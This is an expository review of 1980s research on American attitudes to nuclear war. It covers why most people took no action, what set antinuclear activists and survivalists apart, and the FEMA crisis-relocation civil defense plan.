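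Counting preregistrations is a harsh test for old work, since psychologists adopted the practice long after the Cold War. The map starts in 1987, so it leaves out nearly all the surveys from the freeze years, though there is no reason to think those were better on the whole. The most reliable evidence from that period comes from the few national samples, Gallup's and Michigan's, and from trends in questions that pollsters repeated in the same words. It supports the claims that most adults expected to die in a nuclear war, that a large majority wanted a mutual freeze, and that teenagers' worry rose sharply between 1976 and 1982. The evidence is weaker for the one-in-three estimate from Pittsburgh, the rankings of children's worries, and almost everything about how nuclear anxiety affected mental health.

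Of the 483 authors Kause and colleagues counted, 404 published only one article on the subject. They tended to write their own questions, so it is often impossible to tell whether two surveys' results differ because people's views differed or only because the wording did.

The worry did not last. The title of Robert Schatz and Fiske's 1992 review of reactions in several countries refers to the rise and fall of concern in the eighties. Researchers lost interest as well. Most of the articles Kause and colleagues found date from either around the end of the Cold War or 2020 onwards. The recent ones come mainly from political scientists, who more often study whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons than whether people fear them.

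There is little recent evidence on how much people fear nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons, yet Kause and colleagues found few studies of how this had changed public feeling. Most of the scales for measuring this fear date from the last years of the Cold War, and Kause and colleagues recommend rechecking them on present-day samples before using them.

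## Why most people took no action

Although most Americans expected to die in a nuclear war and wanted a mutual freeze, very few did anything about it. Fiske found that the typical person did not write to a newspaper or a member of Congress, join or give money to an antinuclear group, or even sign a petition. Age, sex and social class did not reliably predict who would act.

In a 1984 interview with the Rutgers publication *Matrix*, Peter Sandman, a Rutgers journalism professor and activist who co-wrote *Scared stiff*, said he could think of three rational responses to a likely nuclear war. A person could drop everything and work to prevent it, try to escape it (by moving to New Zealand, say), or decide that nothing would help and enjoy the time left. Instead, people went on saving for their children's college education.

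Writers at the time attributed most people's inaction to numbness, helplessness or ordinary inattention. Which explanation was right mattered for campaigners, because each implied a different response to another frightening speech.

### Numbness

Robert Jay Lifton studied Hiroshima survivors before he turned to how Americans avoided thinking about nuclear weapons. In *Daedalus*, Lifton (2025) describes Vietnam veterans whose psychic numbing, "the inability or disinclination to feel", alternates with anxiety. He had long applied the idea to a public that had never seen a nuclear explosion. In his account, shutting off terror takes effort, which leaves people less energy to act on the danger.

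Lifton thought Americans were avoiding guilt as well as terror. He and Greg Mitchell argued in *Hiroshima in America* that Americans had felt a need to avoid any sense of moral blame for dropping the bomb, according to Columbia University's web page *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*.

In their 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Sandman and Valenti attributed most people's inaction to numbing. They argued that people could hardly be apathetic after the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war, the studies of nuclear winter and the return of the peace movement. Nor was terror paralyzing them, since adults admitted to little fear. Sandman and Valenti concluded that the inactive must be "actively working at not caring". The argument is weaker than it looks, because the polls show that people knew about the danger, but someone can know about a danger and still hardly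 think about it. Sandman and Valenti had no direct evidence that anyone was working at not caring.

Critics mainly objected to speeches like those of Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician who revived the group Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978. She toured the United States describing what a small nuclear warhead would do if it exploded where her audience was sitting. Thousands of activists traced their involvement to one of her talks, and every week hundreds of them tried to give the same talk. Insiders called these speeches "bombing runs". By 1984 the group's executive director, Jane Wales, thought their time had passed. She said she decided this when someone interrupted a speech to say that the audience knew all that and wanted to know what they could do. The director of a campus antinuclear group had a similar complaint about courses on nuclear war, which he said left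 many students feeling "more impotent and depressed" than before.

Fear-appeal research at the time seemed to support Caldicott, since two recent reviews had found that scarier messages changed people more. Sandman and Valenti replied that the experiments dealt with people who cared too little, such as students who didn't wear seat belts or hadn't had a tetanus shot. Describing the horrors of house fires may persuade a homeowner to buy a smoke alarm, but it doesn't help someone whose house is already burning, and if that person denies there is a fire, it may only strengthen the denial. For ethical reasons, almost nobody had run experiments on people who were already very frightened. Experimenters also had trouble scaring people when they tried. One review found a correlation of only 0.36 between how frightening a message was and how frightened its audience became.

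So they made what they called a wager that a frightening speech would revive the committed, get the attention of the apathetic, and make numb people more numb. A speaker could easily miss the harm, because the people who come up afterwards to say that the talk changed their lives were probably never numb. The wager is plausible, but neither Caldicott's critics nor her admirers had measured how the speeches affected the rest of the audience.

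Sandman and Valenti recommended appealing to anger, love, hope and action instead of fear. Anger directs attention outward, at whoever is responsible for the arms race. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank and a colleague had studied peace activists in the early 1960s and found that the activists' most characteristic emotions were fear and anger. Love gives people someone to protect. In one experiment from that period, messages in favor of community fallout shelters worked better when they described a threat to the listener's family rather than to the listener. Sandman and Valenti's example of combining anger and love was the women's camp at Greenham Common, a cruise missile site in England, where protesters cut through the fence with bolt-cutters and also decorated it with ribbon and keepsakes.

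Sandman and Valenti thought hope required a remedy people could believe in, as the freeze had been for many in 1982, and some picture of a world without nuclear weapons, which the movement had barely begun to describe. Action could also come before hope or the other feelings. Petition-circulators had noticed that people were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before, and Sandman and Valenti explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. A good first step was easy, public and likely to succeed, but not absurdly small beside the threat of nuclear war. They also warned organizers not to make newcomers feel that they knew or cared too little to belong.

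The evidence for anger and love comes mostly from people who were already activists, and they may have become angry after joining. The evidence for hope and action is stronger, but someone who had never heard of numbing and thought people felt powerless would recommend them too.

A campaigner who accepted Lifton's diagnosis of numbness could reasonably go on describing the bomb without softening the message. *Scared stiff* recommends reassurance as the cure for numbness, because it reduces the fear that people are hiding from. Lifton's 1982 article *Beyond psychic numbing*, subtitled "a call to awareness", instead returned to the lesson of Hiroshima and found hope in a growing public awareness that was contributing to the movement.

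### Helplessness

Frank disagreed that buried terror explained people's inaction. In a 1985 letter to Sandman, he wrote that the main obstacle to action was "neither apathy nor terror but simply a feeling of helplessness". On this view, inactive people could feel the danger and had considered it, but they saw nothing useful to do and went back to their lives.

Sandman had said something close to this a year earlier. He suspected that active and inactive people had much the same values but differed in how much they felt they could accomplish. He drew on a study of people living near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. Residents who felt they couldn't leave, because of a mortgage, a job or children in school, were more likely than those who felt free to go to support the plant and think that reopening it would be safe. Sandman concluded that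 people who can't escape a danger try not to see it, and he thought this was healthy. But people who already thought the plant was safe may have made less effort to find a way to leave, and some of the jobs that kept people there may have depended on the plant.

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, put the idea in terms of decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. A person deciding whether to campaign compares what would happen if she did with what would happen if she didn't. If she thinks war is equally likely either way, campaigning takes time and brings her no benefit, however terrible the war would be. Fuld and Nevin attribute the general lack of action to this sense that individual action does not matter.

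Fuld and Nevin add that people who see no difference between the results of acting and not acting may also fail to tell real threats from false ones. Someone locked in a building without a key has much less reason to find out whether the fire alarm is genuine than someone who can leave. If this is right, helplessness makes people worse at judging the danger as well as less willing to act on it. Campaigners who see people misjudge the danger will naturally give them more facts, but Fuld and Nevin expected such education to fail unless it also gave people a sense that their own actions could make a difference.

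Their claim that people widely believed nuclear war was likely is doubtful, because the average adult thought it fairly unlikely within ten years. Their argument doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a person with no influence over a war has no selfish reason to act whether its chance is 5 percent or 50.

People who felt helpless may have been right that protest would achieve little. Frank (1986) wrote in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power* that marches, rallies and conferences had had "no appreciable impact on the nuclear arms race". Every new weapon quickly acquires supporters in the military, industry and the bureaucracy, and once a government has given it an office and a budget, it moves from research to deployment almost automatically. Frank also thought that appeals to fear and compassion would not work on leaders, because people who reach the top of a government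 tend to be optimistic and strong-willed, and they dismiss anyone who makes such appeals as a coward or a sentimentalist.

In his letter to Sandman, Frank admitted that, in trying to combat helplessness, he had perhaps overemphasized the small signs that antinuclear work was starting to influence politics. Telling people that their efforts are working may get them to act, but if the claim is false, they will eventually notice.

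Numbness and helplessness can also reinforce each other. Sandman and Valenti argue that people who feel powerless try not to think about nuclear war, and people who don't want to think about it find it convenient to feel powerless. The right approach still depends on whether fear or powerlessness comes first. If fear does, campaigners should calm people down. If powerlessness does, they need to show that some action works, and how frightening the speech is matters much less.

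### Ordinary inattention

Fiske opened her 1986 review with a story about a friend who had cancer. The friend understood the diagnosis, believed she could do nothing to change the odds, seldom worried about it, and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and adaptable, and others said she was suppressing her fear. Fiske then explained that the friend was the average American and the cancer was nuclear war. Observers couldn't tell from the calm behavior alone whether it reflected good sense or denial.

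Fiske's own explanation starts from the observation that most people pay little attention to politics most of the time and almost never do more than vote, if they do that. Someone who has never written to Congress about taxes or schools is unlikely to write about nuclear weapons. On this view, inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation, because people rarely act on any political issue.

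Sandman noted that people who thought only a stronger arsenal could prevent war should, by the same logic, have been working hard for more weapons, but very few were. The observation fits well here, though he was making a different point. Supporters of a buildup had a president on their side and no obvious reason to feel helpless, yet most of them did nothing either.

Fiske also warned against confusing the size of a disaster with the chance of affecting it. Some analysts thought that even the public as a whole rarely influenced foreign policy. If they were right, she argued, it was not irrational to remain unworried and inactive. Sandman and Valenti had called the same inaction "objectively irrational".

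Fiske argued that frightening messages have only modest effects, good or bad. They bring the subject to mind more often, which strengthens whatever people already think about it. Since most Americans already found nuclear war frightening and favored a freeze, she expected reminders to strengthen both attitudes. She still advised pairing fear with an action that people saw as effective and within their power, because reminders alone would not tell them what to do.

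Some inactive people had also thought about the movement and distrusted it. Sandman said these holdouts worried that it was communist, a con, or a cop-out from hard adult choices. Calming or frightening them would not have helped much. He thought they needed permission from someone they regarded as hardheaded, such as William Colby, a former CIA director who supported the freeze.

### What one citizen's effort was worth

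A made-up example shows why Fiske and *Scared stiff* could reach opposite conclusions about the same behavior. Suppose ten million people wrote letters and attended meetings, and together lowered the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point. Each person's average share of that reduction would be 0.01 ÷ 10,000,000, or one in a billion. About 11 million people voted for freeze referendums in 1982, so a campaign of that size is not far-fetched, though voting takes less effort than campaigning.

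Mailing the letter cuts the citizen's own chance of dying by one in a billion. If she would pay $10 to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of death, that cut is worth one cent to her, and a first-class stamp in 1983 cost 20 cents. If she cares only about herself, she shouldn't mail the letter, however much war terrifies her.

The benefit is much larger if it includes everyone else. If the war would kill all 230 million or so people in the United States, her effort saves 230,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.23 lives on average, though it almost certainly saves nobody and has a tiny chance of saving everybody. At a cent per person, the benefit comes to $2.3 million. Even if she values the evenings she gives up at $200, the campaign is worth her time if she cares about each stranger one ten-thousandth as much as she cares about herself. A sense of moral duty can therefore motivate someone to act when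 self-interest can't.

Considering the benefit to the whole group also leads to inaction. If all ten million people campaign, each one's chance of dying in a war falls by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to each at the same rate. But any one of them could stay home and still get almost all of that benefit from the others' work. If they all reason this way, nobody campaigns and nobody gets the benefit.

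Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, connected this kind of trap to the failure to prevent nuclear war. He proposed "superrationality", the idea that people who face the same choice and reason equally well will reach the same answer, so each should choose what she would want all of them to choose. He tried a version of the problem on twenty friends, as a game with cash prizes. Six cooperated and won $15 each, while the other fourteen won $43 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have won $57. If people chosen by an expert on the problem didn't all cooperate, the general public was unlikely to do so by reasoning alone. Organizations can get people to cooperate more easily, because a member who sees a hall full of other members has evidence that they will take part too.

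The 0.23 figure depends entirely on the one-in-a-billion figure. If Frank was right that protest had achieved nothing, the true value could be close to zero. If a freeze would have made war more likely, the value is negative. Sandman said that about once a month he woke in a cold sweat wondering whether he was on the wrong side.

It also shows that a scarier speech can add little. Convincing people that war would kill everyone, when they had thought half would survive, only doubles their estimate of what a letter is worth, while convincing them that letters work ten times better than they had thought multiplies it by ten.

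### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What inactive people feel | What another frightening talk does | What would get them to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbness | Terror that they have shut off | Makes them number | Less fear, then anger, love, hope and an easy first step |
| Helplessness | Concern, with no use for it | Little, or makes them feel worse | Evidence that action works |
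| Inattention | Little most days, but real concern when the subject comes up | Brings the subject to mind for a while | Regular reminders and something effective to do |

Low reported worry is consistent with every explanation in the table. A numb person says she seldom worries because she has shut the feeling off, a helpless person because she sees no use in worrying, and an inattentive person because the subject seldom comes up. The reports are also hard to interpret. Women sometimes reported more anxiety about nuclear war than men, and college students more than their parents, but Fiske could not say whether they felt more anxiety or were just more willing to report it. She suspected that whatever stops people from admitting worry to an interviewer may also stop them from admitting it to themselves.

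Questionnaires can't distinguish buried fear from no fear, so the claim that people were numb is too easy to confirm. Testing it requires separate evidence of the hidden feeling. Lifton's veterans provided that evidence through their flashbacks and bouts of rage, and everyone knew what they had been through. Most Americans had no comparable symptoms, and the war they were avoiding thinking about hadn't happened.

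Some people did describe experiencing something like numbing. *Splitting Atomic Minds* (2024), a history of the British psychoanalyst Hanna Segal and the fear of nuclear war, discusses letters that people wrote about their nuclear nightmares. One woman, Carol, described a breakdown in which she felt she had to choose between a madness that stayed in touch with reality and a superficial sanity that ignored the threat. Her letter is good evidence that the experience exists but weak evidence of how common it was, since people who write to strangers about their nightmares are unusual. Fiske had the same reservation about therapists' reports. She wanted in-depth interviews with a representative sample of the public, which, as far as she knew, nobody had done.

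Later work has not clearly filled the gap. Kause and colleagues found that some researchers now use "psychic numbing" to explain why people are insensitive to the number of deaths a nuclear weapon would cause. That insensitivity is different from blocking out one's own terror.

People's actions are more informative than how worried they said they were. The person who interrupted the speech to ask what to do was neither numb nor inattentive, though people who go to antinuclear talks are not typical. The petition signers who read the leaflet afterwards are harder to reconcile with the idea that people were deeply avoiding their feelings, because signing was enough to get them to look.

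The history of public concern also counts against numbing as a general explanation. Boyer attributes the decline in concern after 1963 partly to a perception that the risk had diminished, and people who think a danger has passed have no fear to suppress. Sandman and Valenti accepted his account for the 1960s but thought the 1980s were different.

Inattention alone does not easily explain why most people took no action. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment to explain why people acted on their environmental attitudes but not on their nuclear ones. If people simply ignored public issues, they should have neglected both. Helplessness explains the difference better, because a household can recycle or save energy by itself but can do nothing comparable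 about missiles. Helplessness probably accounts for more of the inaction than numbing does, and ordinary inattention accounts for much of the rest.

Psychologists went on looking for what held people back. Gilbert's *The Dynamics of Inaction* (1988), published in *American Psychologist*, has the subtitle "Psychological factors inhibiting arms control activism", which implies that people would act if nothing stopped them. Fiske, by contrast, thought the activists' activity mainly needed explaining, because their attitudes were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's.

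## What set activists apart

Activists felt much as other Americans did about nuclear war, but Fiske found two differences in study after study. Activists thought about nuclear war often, perhaps several minutes a day, and they had an unusually strong sense that citizens could do something about it.

An activist in these studies might only have written to a member of Congress and given money to an antinuclear group, but that was still far more than the average person did. Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, estimated that even the huge New York rally of June 1982 drew only about a third of one percent of the population.

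### Preventing a war or surviving one

The psychologists Tyler and McGraw (1983) interviewed members of a nuclear freeze organization, a survivalist organization and the general public. Grossmark (1990) describes their questions in *Psychological Responses to Nuclear War*, a dissertation on Lifton's work. Some were about nuclear war, such as whether it was inevitable and how far citizens could influence whether it happened. Others were about people's sense of control in general, such as whether they agreed that in world affairs "most of us are the victims of forces we can neither understand nor control".

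Freeze members thought nuclear war could be prevented but not survived, while survivalists thought the opposite. On Fiske's reading of the surveys, most ordinary citizens did not think it was preventable or survivable.

| | Nuclear war is survivable | Nuclear war is not survivable |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens can prevent it** | Both campaigning and preparing make sense | Activists: write, vote, march and donate |
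| **Citizens cannot prevent it** | Survivalists: build a shelter, store food and water, plan an evacuation | Most of the public: carry on as normal |

A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war is the chance that the war happens multiplied by her chance of dying if it does. Activists tried to make war less likely, while survivalists tried to improve their own odds of living through it. The average person in Pittsburgh put the chance of war at one in three. If someone who agreed expected to die in a war but believed a shelter would give her an even chance of living, building one would cut her estimated risk of death from 33 percent to 17 percent, whereas the letter-writer in the earlier example cut hers by one in a billion.

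Survivalists could act from self-interest, but activists needed a sense of duty, and Tyler and McGraw's activists seem to have had one. They blamed governments for the risk of war but also thought citizens could and should prevent it. Survivalists held historical forces responsible.

Convincing survivalists that shelters are useless is not enough to make them activists. Those who still think war is inevitable join the majority who do nothing.

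The table leaves out how likely people thought war was. The "romanticists" in the Colorado State study trusted human goodness to prevent a war, so they had no reason to campaign or build shelters. It also matters how people thought war would be prevented. A supporter of Reagan's buildup could call war preventable and mean that missiles would prevent it, so Tyler and McGraw's question about the influence of citizens is more useful than a question about prevention alone.

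Both activists and survivalists thought war more likely than the public did. Survivalists said they weren't worried about it, presumably because they expected to live through it. Activists also believed in a remedy, but they worried significantly more than either of the other groups.

Survivalists also scored low on internal locus of control, the belief that one's own actions shape one's life. Fiske found this surprising in people who had gone to so much trouble. It suggests that people can act against a danger without much general confidence, as long as they believe in the particular action. Activists had both general confidence and belief in the particular action they took.

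The Colorado State team got a different picture of survivalists when it asked 308 undergraduates to rate eight statements, each expressing a different outlook on nuclear war. Grossmark reports that the students who agreed that war was likely but survivable with adequate precautions gave it the lowest probability of any group, which is hard to make sense of. Agreeing with a statement on a form is much easier than joining a survivalist organization, so Tyler and McGraw's interviews are probably the better guide to people who actually prepared. The students who worried most were the "stoics", who saw war as a distinct possibility and thought there wasn't much anyone could do. They belong in the bottom right of the table with most of the public, who, unlike them, reported little worry.

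### How large the differences were

Darland's thesis has the most detailed numbers. She gave an hour-long questionnaire to 34 activists and 59 other people around East Lansing, Michigan. Most of the activists belonged to local branches of groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and Mobilization for Survival.

She also scored everyone on a 15-item scale of antinuclear activity, with each item scored from 0 (would never do it) to 5 (did it regularly). Activists averaged 57 points and the others 26. Someone who had done nothing on the list but was willing to do all of it would have scored 30, so the "nonactivists" were on average fairly open to activism.

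The table below shows the difference between the two groups on each measure (as d, converted from Darland's test statistics) and each measure's correlation with the activity scale.

| Measure | Gap between groups (d) | Correlation with antinuclear activity |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with current nuclear policy | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| Conventional political participation | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| How likely nuclear war is | 1.2 | 0.66 |
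| How destructive it would be | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Sense of efficacy | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Belief that protest tactics work | 0.8 | 0.50 |

These gaps are far larger than the average effect of 0.29 in the fear-appeal experiments, mostly because Darland recruited people from opposite ends of the range. Comparing marathon runners with people who never exercise would also show a very large gap in fitness, but we would learn little from it about how much difference a running leaflet makes.

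Activists differed from nonactivists much more in their disagreement with policy than in their sense of efficacy. On a scale of 1 to 7, activists averaged 5.2 on the efficacy items and nonactivists 4.4, so even the nonactivists were slightly hopeful. The large gap on policy seems to contradict Fiske's finding that activists held only somewhat stronger attitudes than everyone else. The likely explanation is that she relied heavily on questions about a mutual freeze, which most people favored. Darland's items were more divisive and covered Reagan's weapons spending, trust in the Soviets, and whether more missiles made the country safer.

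Activists also thought war more likely than not. Their answers to three questions about different periods averaged 4.0 on a scale where 0 meant almost impossible, 3 a 50-50 chance and 6 almost inevitable. The others averaged 2.5.

Activists had stronger emotional responses to nuclear war than the others did, except on an item about feeling depressed or helpless, where the two groups did not differ. If helplessness simply stopped people from acting, activists should have reported less of it. Some apparently felt helpless and acted anyway. But this is only one item, and other studies that Fiske reviewed did find less hopelessness among activists.

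The study has weaknesses, most of which Darland acknowledges. The activists were about nine years older than the others and had two more years of education. Of the 59 nonactivists, 39 were students in a psychology course on social movements. They were probably more interested in the subject than most people, which would have narrowed the gaps between the groups. Darland was also close to the movement. She thanked members of Mobilization for Survival for their friendship, and she recruited some activists because she already knew they were active. This was not unusual in the field. Kause and colleagues note that in 1982 members of the American Psychological Association widely supported a resolution calling for an immediate halt to the nuclear arms race.

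Another difficulty is that nearly everything the questionnaire measured was correlated. Eleven of the scales had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another, and Darland found only one underlying pattern, which accounted for 84 percent of the variation they shared. The sum of all eleven scales had a correlation of 0.84 with activity. People who worried, thought war likely, disliked Reagan's policy and felt able to influence events were largely the same people, so we can't tell from the data which of these beliefs led them to act.

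Some of the overlap came from the questions, because the efficacy scale included the statement "I follow what's going on in government most of the time", which measures interest in politics at least as much as people's confidence in their own influence.

### Whether activists were the most frightened

Studies reached different conclusions about whether fear was related to activism. In the Pittsburgh telephone survey of 65 adults, people who did more antinuclear work described nuclear war in more concrete detail, but their images were no more emotional. People who found nuclear war more plausible were less likely to act, and the researchers suggested that accepting the possibility of war might lead people to numb themselves.

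The survey's sample of 65 is too small to settle much, especially since few respondents had taken any action. In a sample that size, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the survey would have missed a real correlation of 0.2 more than half the time. Tyler and McGraw found larger gaps in worry, and Darland found a correlation of 0.61 between emotional response and activity. Both results suggest that emotion and activism were related.

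In a British study that Grossmark describes, Thearle and Weinreich-Haste asked 60 adolescents to write advice to someone who had written to a newspaper's "agony column" about their fear of nuclear war. They also asked whether the young people could personally do anything about nuclear issues. One group, more often girls, expressed anger or fear, had little trust in politicians and leaned towards protest. Another group also distrusted politicians but felt helpless and did nothing. Both groups included fear and distrust, but they differed in whether they believed they could do something. Grossmark criticizes the study for assuming that anyone who failed to mention nuclear war must be denying their fear.

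*The possibility of nuclear war*, a California dissertation, found that people who were more distressed by the threat tried harder to escape or avoid it, but also tried harder to see something positive in it. Together, how people judged the threat, how they coped and what they felt predicted their activism on the arms race.

A 1985 conference paper by Milburn and Watanabe agrees with much of this. Fiske cites it as finding that activists had a stronger sense of efficacy, thought war more probable, formed more concrete images of it and were more active in other kinds of politics. Activism may also have been associated with abstract images. She gives neither the sample nor the size of any difference, so the paper shows only that another study pointed the same way.

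The activists' concrete images in particular could have come from joining the movement. Physicians for Social Responsibility showed its audiences films of the medical effects of nuclear war, and a person who has seen several of them will describe burns more vividly than someone who has not.

### Testing the health theory on antinuclear action

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) tested whether protection motivation theory, which considers how people judge a threat and its remedies, could predict who intended to take antinuclear action. Fiske reports that the theory did well. People who rated nuclear war as both severe and likely were more inclined to get involved, as were people who felt capable of political action and believed that it worked. She calls the correlation between this sense of efficacy and intention substantial by social science standards but gives no figure. Almost everyone already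 thought nuclear war would be terrible, so differences in perceived threat must have come mostly from how likely people thought it was.

The outcome here was an intention to write to a senator, which is easier to state than to carry out. People who like to seem consistent are also likely to state that intention after saying that political action works.

The theory also leaves out whether a person approves of the government. A smoker can want healthy lungs without disapproving of anyone, but a protester usually thinks officials are getting something wrong. Marsh's 1977 study of "protest potential", meaning people's stated willingness to take unorthodox political action, found that efficacy predicted it only when combined with low political trust. People who felt capable but trusted the government saw no need to protest, and people who felt incapable were unwilling whether or not they trusted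 it.

This helps explain why supporters of the arms buildup did so little for their cause. Darland tried to test the idea but had to drop her trust scale because respondents kept arguing with the questions. One wrote that officials almost always tell the truth "as they see it". Still, the largest gap she found, in disagreement with current policy, is what we would expect from Marsh's finding.

Fiske found that activists also saw support for their activity among family, friends and people they admired. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, the 1992 survey of the arms race and the environment, found that activists on both issues differed from inactive people in social influences, perceived threat, knowledge, sense of moral responsibility and "tactical efficacy", but not in perceived collective control. Tactical efficacy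 is roughly the belief that particular kinds of action work, so it is close to response efficacy. Activists seem to have differed from inactive people more in thinking that a letter or a petition was worthwhile than in how much control they thought people had collectively.

### What the experiments found

These comparisons can't establish causation. Randomly assigning people different messages and recording who acts afterwards can provide better evidence of it.

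One of the three studies in McClenney and Neiss (1989) was an experiment that compared a frightening message with an efficacy-building message and plain information. In the experiment, fear made men less active and women more active. They attributed the difference to a "macho" response that men learn, in which a frightened man shows that he isn't frightened by doing nothing.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits the British study, where the angry and fearful adolescents who leaned towards protest were more often girls. But researchers can easily come up with this kind of explanation after seeing the result. If the two effects are real and about equal in size, a study that didn't separate men from women would have found that fear had no effect.

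McClenney and Neiss emphasize how the frightening message differed from the other two, but the comparison between the efficacy message and plain information is more important for the question of efficacy. They don't report that people who got the efficacy message did more than people who simply got the facts. This is disappointing for anyone who thought that telling people they could make a difference would turn them into activists. But one message in one sitting may be too little to change a long-held belief, so the result doesn't rule out that a real change in efficacy would matter.

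Some preexisting traits did predict behavior. People who showed less denial were more likely to act, as were those who said beforehand that they intended to.

In another of the three studies, seeing *The Day After* had no significant effect on people's responses to nuclear war, but people with a greater sense of control over political events were more likely to watch it. Antinuclear films are therefore likely to attract people who already feel more politically confident than those who stay away.

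The remaining study used structural modeling, a statistical method that tests whether a proposed chain of causes fits a set of correlations. In the model that fitted, people's attitudes affected their intentions, which affected what they did. The dissertation version, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, adds that denial and a sense of power over political events directly affected intentions. But researchers choose the direction of cause and effect before they run the model, and a model with some of the directions reversed can often fit just as well. The good fit therefore shows only that a sense of power could be a cause of activism.

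### Which came first

Activists may have had more efficacy because efficacy leads people into activism, because activism gives people efficacy, or because both come from a general habit of taking part in politics.

Grossmark raises a problem for Tyler and McGraw's study. People who already thought war was preventable may have been drawn to the freeze organization, or they may have picked up the belief from other members. Interviewing someone who has been a member for two years can't show which happened. A volunteer who had just helped win a town vote on the freeze would have had good reason to feel more effective than she had the year before.

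Darland's data support the habit explanation well. Conventional political participation correlated with antinuclear activity at 0.65, compared with 0.50 for efficacy. Participation and efficacy presumably overlap. If their correlation with each other were 0.48, the average among her scales, then among people with the same level of participation, the correlation between efficacy and antinuclear activity would fall to about 0.28. Among people with equal efficacy, the correlation between participation and antinuclear activity would still be about 0.54.

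That calculation probably understates the effect of efficacy. Researchers had known since the 1950s that people with a stronger sense of political efficacy take more part in ordinary politics. If efficacy is one reason people develop that habit, comparing only people with the same habit removes part of efficacy's effect.

Two accounts of the Pittsburgh survey of 65 people contradict each other. Grossmark says it found no correlation between general political activity and antinuclear activity, and concludes that something other than ordinary political interest was behind the antinuclear activity. Fiske, who ran the survey with two colleagues, cites it three years later as evidence that antinuclear activists tend to be active in other politics too. Her other sources, including Milburn and Watanabe, support her version, as does Darland's much stronger correlation, so antinuclear activists probably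 did tend to be active in other politics, whatever the Pittsburgh survey found.

Survivalists show the limits of the habit explanation, because they went to a lot of trouble despite feeling little political efficacy. Like activists, they thought about nuclear war more than most people did, or at least expected it more, and believed in a particular response to it. A habit of attending meetings can't explain why survivalists stockpiled food, though it can explain why one person who already believed that war was preventable collected signatures when a neighbor with the same belief didn't.

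All three explanations are probably partly true. People who were already politically active were the easiest to recruit, believing that the freeze or the letter would work gave them a reason to choose this cause over others, and working alongside people who agreed with them strengthened that belief. To measure each effect separately, researchers would have had to follow the same people from before they joined until well after.

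Fiske thought that the few people who shared the activists' sense of efficacy had probably been politically active before and could be mobilized again. A campaign could realistically start with them. It is less clear how many other people would have joined if persuaded that protest worked, and estimating that number from the gap in efficacy between activists and everyone else would almost certainly make it too high.

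## Civil defense plans and the physicians' reply

Survivalists were a small minority, but in the early 1980s the federal government was also planning for Americans to live through a nuclear war. In March 1982 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked Congress for the first installment of a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defense program, which it hoped would double the number of people who survived a major Soviet attack. Physicians replied that medicine could do almost nothing for survivors and that the only remedy was prevention.

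### Moving two-thirds of the country

The core of the program was crisis relocation. The most detailed account is *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a General Accounting Office audit for a Senate subcommittee. FEMA had identified some 400 high-risk areas, where about 145 million people lived. Of these areas, 63 held missile fields, bomber bases or submarine ports, about 250 were metropolitan areas of more than 50,000 people, and the rest had other military or economic importance.

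In a grave international crisis, the president and state governors would tell people in danger zones to leave. Over the next three to seven days, the evacuees would travel to nearby "host areas" that Soviet missiles were less likely to hit, and shelter there from fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. In Lane County, Oregon, 203,000 of the 273,000 residents lived in the danger zone. Planners divided the zone into ten sections and mapped a route out of each.

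FEMA estimated that about 40 percent of Americans would survive the initial attack under existing arrangements, and up to 80 percent if the evacuation worked. If these estimates were right, the program was a bargain, since it could save up to 90 million lives in a population of about 230 million for about $18 per American. Someone who put the chance of war at one in three, as the average person in Pittsburgh did, would have cut their estimated chance of dying in it from 20 percent to about 7.

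The numbers depended on warning. FEMA considered a surprise attack very unlikely because the Soviets would need at least a week to evacuate their own cities first. Americans could use that week to evacuate too. But Moscow could see an American evacuation as a sign of attack, just as Washington would see a Soviet one, and would then have a reason to strike before the cities emptied.

The Center for Defense Information (1982), a research group critical of the plan, listed other conditions. The attack could not come too early or too late, the Soviets could not attack the host areas, and food had to reach those areas. Moving prisoners, the old and the sick would be especially hard. A false alarm would also make people slower to leave the next time.

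FEMA was more hopeful about how people would behave. It argued in its March 1982 budget paper that most people in earlier evacuations, in peacetime and in the Second World War, had followed instructions that made sense to them. The paper appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War* (1982), an information pack for people who wrote to Congress about the subject. FEMA planned to print its instructions and maps in local telephone directories.

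The auditors checked progress on the plans but did not judge these assumptions. By the autumn of 1983 planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 "initial" plans, which covered moving and receiving people, and none of the "enhanced" plans, which were supposed to cover tasks such as shipping food and medical supplies to the host areas. Only 5 of the 30 most populous risk areas, home to about 84 million people, had even an initial plan, partly because the states had done the small, easy places first. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to take evacuees from Maryland and Washington, D.C., with almost no coordination among the three. Congress had provided no money that year to stock shelters with food and water.

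Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982) mocked the plan's emergency change-of-address cards, which would keep the mail coming, and its three-foot-deep holes, which people would cover with doors and dirt. The most famous remark about such holes came from T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, who recommended piling three feet of dirt over the doors. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he told the journalist Robert Scheer. Scheer took the title of his book *With Enough Shovels* from the remark, and critics of the administration quoted it for years.

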